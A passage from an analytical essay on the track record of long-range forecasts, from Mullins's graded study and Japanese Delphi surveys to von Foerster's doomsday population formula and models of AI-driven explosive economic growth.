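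Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out why errors grow. They treated cost as a random walk. Each year it falls by the average percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks add up. The average itself is also uncertain, because a forecaster has only a limited number of past years from which to estimate it. In the simplest version:

typical error = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*² / *n*)

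*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the lead time in years, and *n* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend and is the larger of the two when *τ* exceeds *n*. The table shows the results for yearly shocks of about 15%. The actual cost should be within the listed factor of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

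| Lead time | With 5 years of data | With 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies and found that it described the actual forecast errors well once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Allowing for this makes the ranges somewhat wider than those in the table. The forecasts were not very precise, but forecasters using the method could estimate roughly how imprecise they were, which Kahn and Wiener and the Japanese experts could not do.

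Both studies have a selection problem. People keep long cost records for technologies that succeed, and Farmer and Lafond dropped the ones that showed no clear improvement. Costs can rise instead, as building costs did for nuclear power in the United States. The laws also apply only to things that people already make. A forecaster in 1980 could have used them to estimate how cheap memory chips might become, but not to predict that someone would invent the World Wide Web.

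### Why computing did better

Each of Albright's nine fields had only a few forecasts, so computing and communications could have led by luck. If each field had 11 forecasts, each with a 45% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one field scoring 80% or more would be about one in eight. But information technology forecasts also did well in Japan, where different experts chose the topics. The table shows NISTEP's results for some of the fields in its first two surveys.

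| Field | 1971 survey, fully true | 1971, at least partly | 1976 survey, fully true | 1976, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 34% | 65% | 42% | 64% |
| Space | 35% | 57% | 44% | 94% |
| Health and medical care | 19% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| Energy | 13% | 25% | 14% | 24% |
| Transport | 10% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| All fields | 26% | 64% | 21% | 63% |

The results for space look surprisingly good, partly because the panels left out 14 of the 32 space topics in the 1976 survey, which were due after 1996 and had not yet come true. With these included, 25% of the space topics had fully come true, compared with 37% for information. The forecasts about sending people into space failed, but the space topics also included modest ones, such as collecting data from unmanned probes to the outer planets. NISTEP listed that topic among those that had come true early, although it included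 Pluto, which no probe reached until 2015.

The choice and wording of items partly explain the difference between fields. Many companies already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" was a much safer forecast than human hibernation. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", would have come true with any of these methods. More specific forecasts were less successful, even in communications. Japanese experts expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, and car navigation with fibre-optic gyroscopes. The internet and satellite positioning provided these services instead.

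Albright's preferred explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trends to see what would become affordable. Lower costs also let more people experiment with the equipment, which kept the trends going.

Dates are also easier to forecast for technologies that improve quickly. Suppose a forecaster is wrong by a factor of two about how cheap a technology must become before people buy it. If its cost falls by 35% a year, the forecast date will be off by less than two years, but if its cost falls by 5% a year, the date will be off by more than 13 years. Farmer and Lafond found that the costs of fast-improving technologies also fluctuate more, which partly offsets this advantage.

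But not every trend of 1967 continued. Airliners had been getting faster for decades, and forecasters who extended that trend expected supersonic travel for everyone. Most airliners today fly no faster than the jets of 1960. The trend in chips lasted because making transistors smaller also made them cheaper and faster, and engineers were still far from the physical limits. The best chemical rocket fuels of the 1960s, by contrast, were already close to the limit of what chemistry allows.

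Demand was also important. Companies and households bought each new generation of computers, which paid for the next one. Space travel depended on government funding, and NASA's share of US federal spending fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% ten years later. Demand also explains much of the failure in energy. Japan's 1976 survey came soon after the oil crisis and included many topics on substitutes for oil, such as liquid fuel from coal. When oil became cheap again, there was little demand for them. The experts surveyed had made the same mistake as the economists who expected oil prices to keep rising.

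Regulation is a weaker explanation, at least for medicine. Unlike a new computer, a new drug needs years of trials to show that it is safe and effective before a company can sell it. But Yokoo reports that the panels blamed technical difficulties for more than three-quarters of the medical topics that did not come true. The panels made these judgements afterwards, and a drug that fails its trials might count as either a technical or a regulatory failure. Still, no regulator blocked a treatment for the spread of cancer. Public opposition and regulation did more to hold back nuclear technology, where the panels gave social problems as a main reason for the failure of several topics.

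These explanations don't make every aspect of computing easy to predict. In the 1971 survey, 50% of the topics on basic information technology had fully come true by 1996, but only 20% of those on what society would use it for had, which is below the average for all fields.

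## Grading hundreds of forecasts at once

Checking forecasts one at a time gives too few cases to show whether some methods or subjects do better than others. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded more than 400, many from documents discussed above. About a third came true near the forecast date. Both this rate and her finding that forecasts were no less accurate at longer lead times depend heavily on the grading rule. The differences she found between methods are less reliable than you would expect from such a large sample.

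### How Mullins graded the forecasts

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, commissioned the study to learn how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. Its staff chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. They extracted 769 forecasts for at least ten years ahead from the other 16, and judged 761 precise enough to check. They determined the outcomes of 435, usually from at least two independent sources.

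A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the forecast date. A ten-year forecast for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters gave a range of years, the event had to happen within it. By this standard, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

The team gave vague words fixed meanings. "Several" meant four to ten, "soon" meant within one to five years, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30%. They left out forecasts that something "could" happen and treated "likely" as a claim that it would. A forecaster who was 65% sure therefore got the same credit or blame as one who was 99% sure.

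| Field | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 19% |

The next table gives the results for the documents with the most forecasts, and for Leontief's study.

| Document | Main method, as Mullins classified it | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
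| *Outlook for Space* (NASA) | quantitative trends | 28 | 68% |
| UN study of urban and rural population, 1969 | quantitative trends | 40 | 43% |
| *A Forecast of Space Technology* (NASA) | qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| UN study of the world economy, 1990 | models | 38 | 39% |
| *The Year 2000* | scenarios | 32 | 38% |
| *Global 2000* | models | 49 | 37% |
| *Facing the Future* (Interfutures) | scenarios | 76 | 25% |
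| *The Future of the World Economy* (Leontief) | models | 16 | 25% |
| RAND forecasting study, 1964 | expert opinion | 61 | 18% |

These percentages come from Mullins's counts, and a few differ from the ones she printed, such as 18% for the economy and 16% for the RAND study. The team could grade only three forecasts from *The Limits to Growth*, and two succeeded.

Grouped by method, quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, qualitative trends 41%, models 38%, scenarios 30% and expert opinion 16%.

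### How a large error can pass

*Global 2000* shows how generous the 30% rule can be. It came out in 1980, so its forecasts for 2000 had six years' leeway on either side, from 1994 to 2006. It projected a population of 6.35 billion, which the world reached in 2002 by the UN's current estimates, so that forecast passes easily. It also projected that output would be 2.45 times its 1975 level. Output reached that level in 2005, according to World Bank data, so this forecast passes too, even though it was about 13% too high for 2000.

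The size of the error that can pass depends on how fast the quantity grows. If it grows at a rate *g* after the target date and the lead time is *T* years, then

largest overestimate that passes = (1 + *g*)^(0.3*T*) − 1

| Growth per year | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 3% | 9% | 19% | 30% |
| 7% | 23% | 50% | 84% |

The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, so a 20-year forecast of it could be eight times too high and still pass. But if a quantity stops growing just below the forecast level, the forecast fails even though the error is small. In 1978 the OECD forecast that 74.9% of working-age Danish women would have jobs in 1990. The share that year was about four points lower, and its highest level through 2016 was 74.1%, so the forecast failed.

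In 1969 the UN forecast that South Asia would have 49 urban inhabitants per square kilometre in 2000. The actual figure was 63, so the forecast was 22% too low, a much larger error than the Danish one. The forecast still passed because the region had reached 49 in about 1992, within the nine-year margin allowed.

Forecasts of average growth rates had no such leeway. *Global 2000*'s projection of world output passes when graded as a level, but would fail if graded as a growth rate, because it projected 3.6% a year and actual growth was 3.1%. This probably explains part of the economic forecasts' low score, since many Interfutures forecasts were growth rates, but not all of it, because some missed by a wide margin. Interfutures forecast that productivity per worker would grow by 5.5% a year in Italy and 4.1% in France, and growth in both countries was only around 2%.

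### Better than a guess?

Mullins concluded that all the methods beat an uninformed guess. To define the guess, she assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. That is the longest lead time in her sample, 36 years, plus the largest timing error, 23 years, after she had removed 12 extreme cases. The chance that a guess succeeds is the number of years in the window divided by 59:

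chance of success = (1 + 0.6*T*) / 59

For a 20-year forecast this is 13/59, or 22%. She got 21% by averaging over every lead time from one year to 36. But all her forecasts had lead times of at least ten years, and averaging from ten years to 36 gives 25%. On the other hand, the formula makes the guess look better than it should, because it assumes that every event eventually happens, and only 236 of the 423 events left in her analysis had happened.

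Her statistical test also started from the wrong assumption, that each method was at least as good as guessing. She rejected this only if chance was unlikely to explain how badly the method did. Excluding the extreme cases, expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% expected from guessing. She still counted it as better than guessing because the shortfall was small enough to be chance. If the test starts from the opposite assumption, trends and models still count as better than guessing, but expert opinion does not. Scenarios succeeded 31% of the time, which is clearly better than a guessing rate of 21% but not clearly better than one of 25%.

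### Lead time

Mullins found almost the same success rate at every lead time and concluded that no lead time gave more accurate forecasts than another. The last column below uses her formula to calculate the success rate expected from guessing.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Succeeded | Success rate of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

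The success rate stayed level only because the window grew wider. Ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would have, while the longest ones may have done little better than guessing. An earlier study by the same company, published by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that technology forecasts were less accurate beyond ten years. Mullins's results don't contradict this, because she had no shorter forecasts to compare.

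Comparing the accuracy of short-range and long-range forecasts is difficult even with a better scoring rule, because people ask different questions about the near and distant future. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, a blogger's analysis, covers about 90,000 forecasts made up to ten years ahead on Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites where people give probabilities for future events. Forecasts on any one question became more accurate as the date approached. But forecasts were no less accurate on questions that took longer to settle, perhaps because people who ask about the distant future mostly ask about things that change slowly.

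Some of the improvement on a single question comes simply from time passing. If someone asks in January whether an earthquake will strike a city by December, the question becomes easier with each month that passes without one, although nobody has got better at predicting earthquakes. The blogger also tried to calculate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. When he pooled all the forecasts, his estimate ranged from one day to 18 years, depending on the website and the type of curve he fitted.

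Scores for the futurist Ray Kurzweil allow a fairer comparison, because he made his predictions for 2009 and 2019 at the same time, in 1999. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that about half of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true. Among those for 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. His accuracy fell sharply between the ten-year and 20-year predictions, though he is only one forecaster, and a very bold one.

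### Methods and documents

Mullins's comparison of methods is in effect a comparison of a few documents. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Its experts answered questions about automation, weapons, space and medicine, often in loose terms. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Armies had used the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's team recorded the event as happening 42 years early and counted the forecast as a failure. Gordon and Helmer must have meant something more advanced. The expert forecasts may have scored low because they came from experts, but the subjects or the wording could equally be the reason.

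One NASA volume, published in 1975 on managing information from space, raises the success rate of quantitative trends by supplying half of their 38 successes. Some of its forecasts could hardly fail, such as those that engineers would develop larger space antennas and that satellites would use smaller and more efficient electronics at some time between 1975 and 2000. Without this volume, quantitative trends succeeded about 37% of the time, about as often as models. Classifying its forecasts as quantitative trends is also doubtful. A researcher in each speciality wrote them, mostly by projecting trends, so someone else could reasonably have called them expert opinion.

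The forecasts within a document also tend to succeed or fail together. Interfutures forecast fast productivity growth for several rich countries, and the slowdown after 1973 made all of these forecasts wrong. Mullins's tests treat each forecast as separate evidence. They give a probability of about one in 10,000 that a gap as large as the one between economic and demographic forecasts would arise by chance. The true probability must be considerably higher, since the evidence comes from only 16 documents.

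The team left 43% of the usable forecasts unverified because they lacked time or reliable data, which is often harder to find for events that never happened. If all of these forecasts failed, the overall success rate would be 20%, and if all succeeded, it would be 63%. The true rate is unlikely to be near either limit, but the unverified forecasts could easily change the ranking of methods or fields.

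Mullins also reported that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early. She could measure timing only for events that had happened, so this finding leaves out forecasts of events that had not happened, all of which were too early. Among the expert forecasts, 19 came true, on average about six years sooner than expected, while 39 had not come true when the team checked. Someone who looked only at the 19 would conclude that the experts had been too cautious.

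### What grading can't show

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy but concluded that he could learn little from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains why he thinks old forecasts are poor evidence in general. Many are too vague to grade. For example, in 1964 the RAND experts expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that exact year.

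Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so, as with Kahn and Wiener's list, it is hard to say what a good success rate would be. There is also usually no baseline forecast to show how difficult the questions were. Fye and Mullins used uninformed guesses as baselines, but Muehlhauser did not find them convincing.

Muehlhauser also objects that the forecasters had little reason to be careful if nobody planned to check their work, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever checked it. Without randomised trials, it is hard to tell which methods made forecasts more accurate. Forecasters today may also differ from those of the 1960s and 1970s. Many of his colleagues had trained in estimating probabilities and knew to start from how often similar events had happened before, but they wrote their forecasts quickly and often in vague terms.

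These objections apply most strongly to overall success rates. They matter less for forecasts of quantities such as population and world output, which have a clear unit, decades of data and an obvious trend to use as a baseline. For these forecasts, the size of the error is more informative than a pass-or-fail grade.

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock had produced some of the best evidence, because Tetlock asked experts precise questions and had them give probabilities. People often cite his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, for the claim that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had declined towards chance, but less than he had expected. Few ten-year forecasts had come due by then, and most of the forecasts Tetlock called long-term looked only three to five years ahead.

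In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for longer-range forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 and covering up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. It is therefore more useful to ask which subjects are predictable, and for how long, than to ask whether people can forecast the long-term future in general.

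Forecasters who give probabilities could provide some of the answer without a long wait. They are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a group has been well calibrated over one and five years. If its members answer nearly every 20-year question with the long-run average for that kind of event, they are in effect admitting that they know nothing more. Confident answers would suggest that they do know more, provided their calibration holds over 20 years, which can't be checked until those years have passed.

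### Science fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people had predicted technology when their fame did not depend on being right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb's researchers collected about a third of the writers' non-fiction and picked out every prediction about technology they could find in it. They rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for a prescient idea with no trend behind it. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

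| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate, difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also thought that much ground transport would float a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by the early 1980s. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor, and called their overall record "fine".

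The figures depend on judgment calls. If the ambiguous predictions count as misses, the success rates drop to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average lead time of the same writer's dated ones. Across all three writers, only 18 difficult predictions about what technology could do had both a definite date and a clear result, and 11 of those were correct.

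The difficulty ratings are also guesses by people who already knew the outcome. Clarke's predictions rated hard came true more often than his predictions as a whole, which is odd if the scale measures difficulty. Arb lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's correct prediction that people would be able to contact each other anywhere on earth, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked the prediction as incorrect. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961, and the first astronauts landed on the moon in 1969, so the grade makes sense only if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. Grading choices also affect the results of much larger surveys. Japan's 1971 Delphi survey was 26% accurate if only fully realised topics count, and 64% accurate if partly realised topics count too.

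The software engineer Dan Luu was much more critical than Karnofsky. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, Luu found futurists' record quite bad overall. He was interested in people who now choose their work by predicting humanity's problems 10 to 50 years ahead. Very few of them have been doing this long enough to have a record, so he examined older forecasters to see which methods had worked.

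Luu's choice of people explains part of the difference. He started from a list of well-known futurists on Wikipedia, including Kurzweil, and found that all those he checked had done badly. For comparison, he then added people he remembered as having predicted well. They tended to know their subject deeply, which plausibly explains their success, but because he chose them for being right, we can't tell from them how often such experts are wrong. Karnofsky's choice avoids this problem, but three writers are a very small sample.

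The two also lack a common standard for a good record. Karnofsky mentions two other studies of old forecasts, with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but says these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. One possible standard is what other educated people believed at the time. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, from reading many old predictions, that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimated what would become possible, and that futurists judged this far better but often expected it too soon. Nobody has tested this systematically.

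Karnofsky and Luu also had different decisions in mind. Karnofsky asked whether predictions of very advanced AI deserve attention, and argued that they would even if they were no better than Asimov's or Heinlein's. Luu doubted that people should base their long-term plans on such predictions. If a third of a forecaster's surprising predictions come true, the next one is worth investigating, but a plan that depends on it coming true will probably fail.

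## Predicting a change in the pace of growth

Most of the forecasts checked so far misjudged how fast a trend would continue. A forecaster can make a much larger mistake when growth changes pace, as economic growth did in the industrial revolution and population growth did after the 1960s. Past data give little warning of such a change, because growth curves that later diverge widely can look almost the same beforehand.

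### Three curves through the same data

Three formulas lie behind most long-range growth forecasts. They differ in how the percentage growth rate depends on the size already reached:

exponential: growth rate = *r*, so *N* = *N*₀ × e^(*rt*)

logistic: growth rate = *r* × (1 − *N* / *M*), so *N* = *M* / (1 + *b* × e^(−*rt*))

hyperbolic: growth rate = *a* × *N*, so *N* = 1 / (*a* × (*t*₀ − *t*))

Here *N* is the size at time *t*, and *r*, *a* and *b* are constants. On an exponential curve, the percentage growth rate stays constant. On a logistic curve, growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling, *M*, because food, space or customers run short. On a hyperbolic curve, a larger quantity grows faster in percentage terms, and the formula reaches infinity at the date *t*₀.

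Suppose a quantity is 100 today and is growing by 2% a year. The table shows its past and future values on each curve, with a ceiling of 400 for the logistic curve.

| Years from now | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 65 | 67 | 71 |
| −10 | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 145 | 149 | 167 |
| 40 | 197 | 223 | 500 |
| 50 | 223 | 272 | infinite |

The three curves' past values differ by at most 9%, so errors of a few per cent in the old data would hide the difference. Even a forecaster who is sure that growth will level off can't tell from past data at what level, because raising the ceiling from 400 to 800 would change the logistic curve's value for 20 years ago by less than 2%.

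The three curves differ more in their growth rates than in their levels. Twenty years ago the quantity was growing by 2.2% a year on the logistic curve, 2% on the exponential one and 1.4% on the hyperbolic one. A forecaster with good yearly data can therefore learn more from whether the growth rate has been rising or falling than from how well a curve fits the totals.

### The doomsday formula

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* that sent the world's population to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years:

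*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming hunger and danger, and grow faster. On their curve, the population doubles in about half the time left before the final date.

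The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the published date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The table compares the formula's results with the UN's 2024 revision, as reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
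|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | +237% | 14% | 0.9% |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. On current estimates, the formula's total was too low before about 1994 and too high afterward, so it matched the real total only briefly. For 2000, even the UN's 1958 forecast was much more accurate.

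The growth rate gave an earlier warning than the totals. It peaked in 1963 and fell below the formula's rate around 1974, some 20 years before the totals crossed. Researchers may date the break so differently because they use different measures. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s, while Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, says the population left the curve only after 2000.

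Even if we move the final date to the end of the margin of five and a half years and keep the other constants, the formula gives about 15 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the real number. The margin reflected how widely the old estimates scattered around the curve, but not the chance that the curve would stop applying.

The data also did not fix the date as firmly as the margin suggested. According to Yakovenko, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried final dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000, and could fit all three by using exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

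Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that the population would become infinite if growth continued as it had for two thousand years. They did not expect this to happen, and they wanted governments to prevent it by bringing the average family down to just over two children. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that critics wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that the authors defended it vigorously. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists their 1962 reply, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". But they had also written that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, which sounds much more like a forecast.

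Yakovenko refitted the curve to modern data and got a final date of 2030, but only by starting in 1700. Before then, population followed a much slower curve, which would have led to about 0.8 billion people today. A forecast made in 1690 by extending that curve would have been too low by a factor of ten, a much larger error than the 1960 formula made for 2020.

He replaces the infinite population in 2030 with a peak of 8.23 billion in the same year. This is a poor forecast. By the UN's estimates, which are slightly higher than the World Bank figures he used, the population reached that number in mid-2025 and was still growing by 0.8% a year in 2026. The curve he chose avoids infinity smoothly but ignores population momentum.

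### Why more people stopped meaning faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of the hyperbolic pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It is a loop with three links. More people have more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use the result. More ideas let the same land produce more food. More food then lets more people survive, and the loop starts again. In his simplest model:

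growth rate of technology = *g* × population

When most people live near subsistence, population grows about as fast as technology allows. Its growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, so population follows a hyperbolic curve.

Kremer also tested his theory without fitting a curve to ancient population totals. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from Europe, Asia and Africa. If his theory was right, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached them. The larger a region was, the further it had advanced, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. But there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

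The third link broke because people well above subsistence used most of the gains to live better instead of raising more children, and later chose smaller families. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. That is true of von Foerster's formula, but his article urged people to have smaller families.

New ideas still increased output, but they no longer increased the number of people who could come up with more ideas. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this stopped growth from accelerating towards infinity. Machines made up for slower population growth in producing goods, but they could not do research. Countries kept the number of researchers growing by moving a larger share of their people into research, which they can't do forever.

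### Kahn's Great Transition

Kahn expected the same turning point, but in his theory of the Great Transition, population and output follow an S-shaped path over about 400 years, from the start of the industrial revolution to 2176. He thought growth would begin to slow between about 1975 and 1985 because people would become richer, move to cities and choose smaller families.

"Turn down" can mean that the percentage growth rate starts to fall or that the amount added each year does. On a logistic curve, the percentage rate falls from the start, while the yearly increase peaks when the curve is halfway to its limit.

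Kahn correctly predicted that population growth would slow, but he got the date wrong for both the growth rate and the yearly increase. StatisticsTimes shows that the rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963. That figure partly reflects China's recovery from famine, but growth still averaged 2.1% over the following decade. The yearly increase peaked at 93.7 million people in 1990. In the period Kahn named, the rate hardly changed, and it was 1.8% in both 1975 and 1985. It had already begun to fall when he wrote, so part of his claim described the recent past.

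He was only partly right about the cause. People in rich, urban countries do have small families. But China's fertility more than halved in the 1970s, when most Chinese were very poor and four-fifths lived in the countryside. The government was pressing couples to marry later and have fewer children. In Bangladesh, also at very low incomes, fertility fell from nearly seven children per woman in the early 1970s to about three in 2000. Contraception, schooling for girls and fewer child deaths explain these cases better than affluence does.

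His date was closer for output, but output has not followed the S-curve he predicted. The post-war boom ended in 1973, just before the period he gave. Since then, world output has grown by about 3% a year at market exchange rates, so the amount added each year has kept rising, whereas it would fall in an economy past the midpoint of an S-curve.

The cause he gave does not fit the 1973 slowdown either. He thought rich people would gradually lose interest in growing richer, but that slowdown came with an oil shock, a slump in productivity and millions of people out of work against their will. His idea fits the slowdown in American growth after 2000 better. In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes most of it to smaller families, an ageing workforce and a shift in spending from goods to services, all of which he sees as results of prosperity.

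### From population to world output

If ideas raise both the number of people and how much each person produces, output should accelerate even more sharply than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds this pattern from the year 1 to 1973. World output followed a "quadratic-hyperbolic" curve, proportional to 1 / (*t*₀ − *t*)², where *t* is the year and *t*₀ is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. Halving the time left before *t*₀ quadruples output on this curve, whereas it would only double a quantity growing hyperbolically.

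The economist Robin Hanson fitted much the same history with a model in which output never becomes infinite. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he described two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each of the first two periods, and each new period brought growth about a hundred times faster than the last. Another speedup of that size would make the economy double in days instead of years. Hanson said the pattern only weakly suggested such a change within a century, which is fair, since the pattern rests on two transitions.

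David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, added random yearly shocks to the hyperbolic model of growth and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the fitted model, the growth rate rises by almost half each time output doubles, and output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could also collapse, not as a literal forecast.

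His model fits the recent past badly. Output grew by about 3% in 2019, but a smooth hyperbolic curve with the same acceleration would need growth of 6% to 7% that year to reach infinity in 2047.

The distant past may not support it much better. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) objects that most figures for early output and population are little more than guesses. DeLong's two estimates of output per head in the year 1 differ almost fourfold, and an error of that size matters a great deal when researchers are trying to tell whether growth was 0.05% or 0.1% a year. Without the early figures, the evidence also fits thousands of years of slow growth followed by a single great acceleration around the industrial revolution.

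Garfinkel's objection weakens the claim that growth accelerated smoothly for millennia, but the industrial revolution alone shows that growth can change pace. Under both Hanson's model and Roodman's, someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have failed to predict it.

### How AI could restore the loop

The population loop broke because richer parents did not have more children. If AI systems could do everything that human workers do, investors could build more workers as easily as they build more factories. Alexander argues that AI could turn money into researchers this way and restart the acceleration.

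Economists usually write output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*)

where *A* is technology, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *α* is often about 0.35. Doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 27%, and each further doubling costs twice as much. Growth through investment alone therefore fades.

If machines can replace workers completely, output becomes *A* × *K*, and doubling the machines doubles output. Suppose that every $3 of machines produces $1 of output a year, that people invest a quarter of output, and that 5% of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 3.3% a year, and this growth does not fade. If technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11.7%. If the machines also do the research that improves technology, a larger economy produces better technology, which makes it grow faster still, as in Kremer's loop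 but with machines in place of people.

Ideas may get harder to find, however. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s without making productivity grow faster. The loop can still accelerate if research effort grows quickly enough. Ignoring wear, a simple condition for this is

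(2 − *a*) / (1 + *β*) > 1 − *a*

Here *a* is the exponent on everything that investment can increase, and *β* measures how much harder research becomes as technology improves. If *β* is 3, roughly what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, doubling technology makes it eight times as hard to keep technology growing at the same rate. Growth then accelerates only if *a* is more than two-thirds. Today *a* is well below that, because investment can't produce workers. With full automation, only land, minerals and similar inputs would be fixed, and *a* might be 0.9.

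Tom Davidson examined this argument for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as 30% a year, which would double the world economy in less than three years. He concluded that it was plausible this century if AI could replace human labour in general, and unlikely otherwise. In his view, the theory predicts the slow growth since the 1960s, because population had stopped responding to output. If he is right, the slowdown doesn't refute the theory, but it also can't count as evidence that AI would restart the loop.

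### Bottlenecks

The acceleration depends on AI replacing people in nearly every task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth, even if everything else gets better very quickly.

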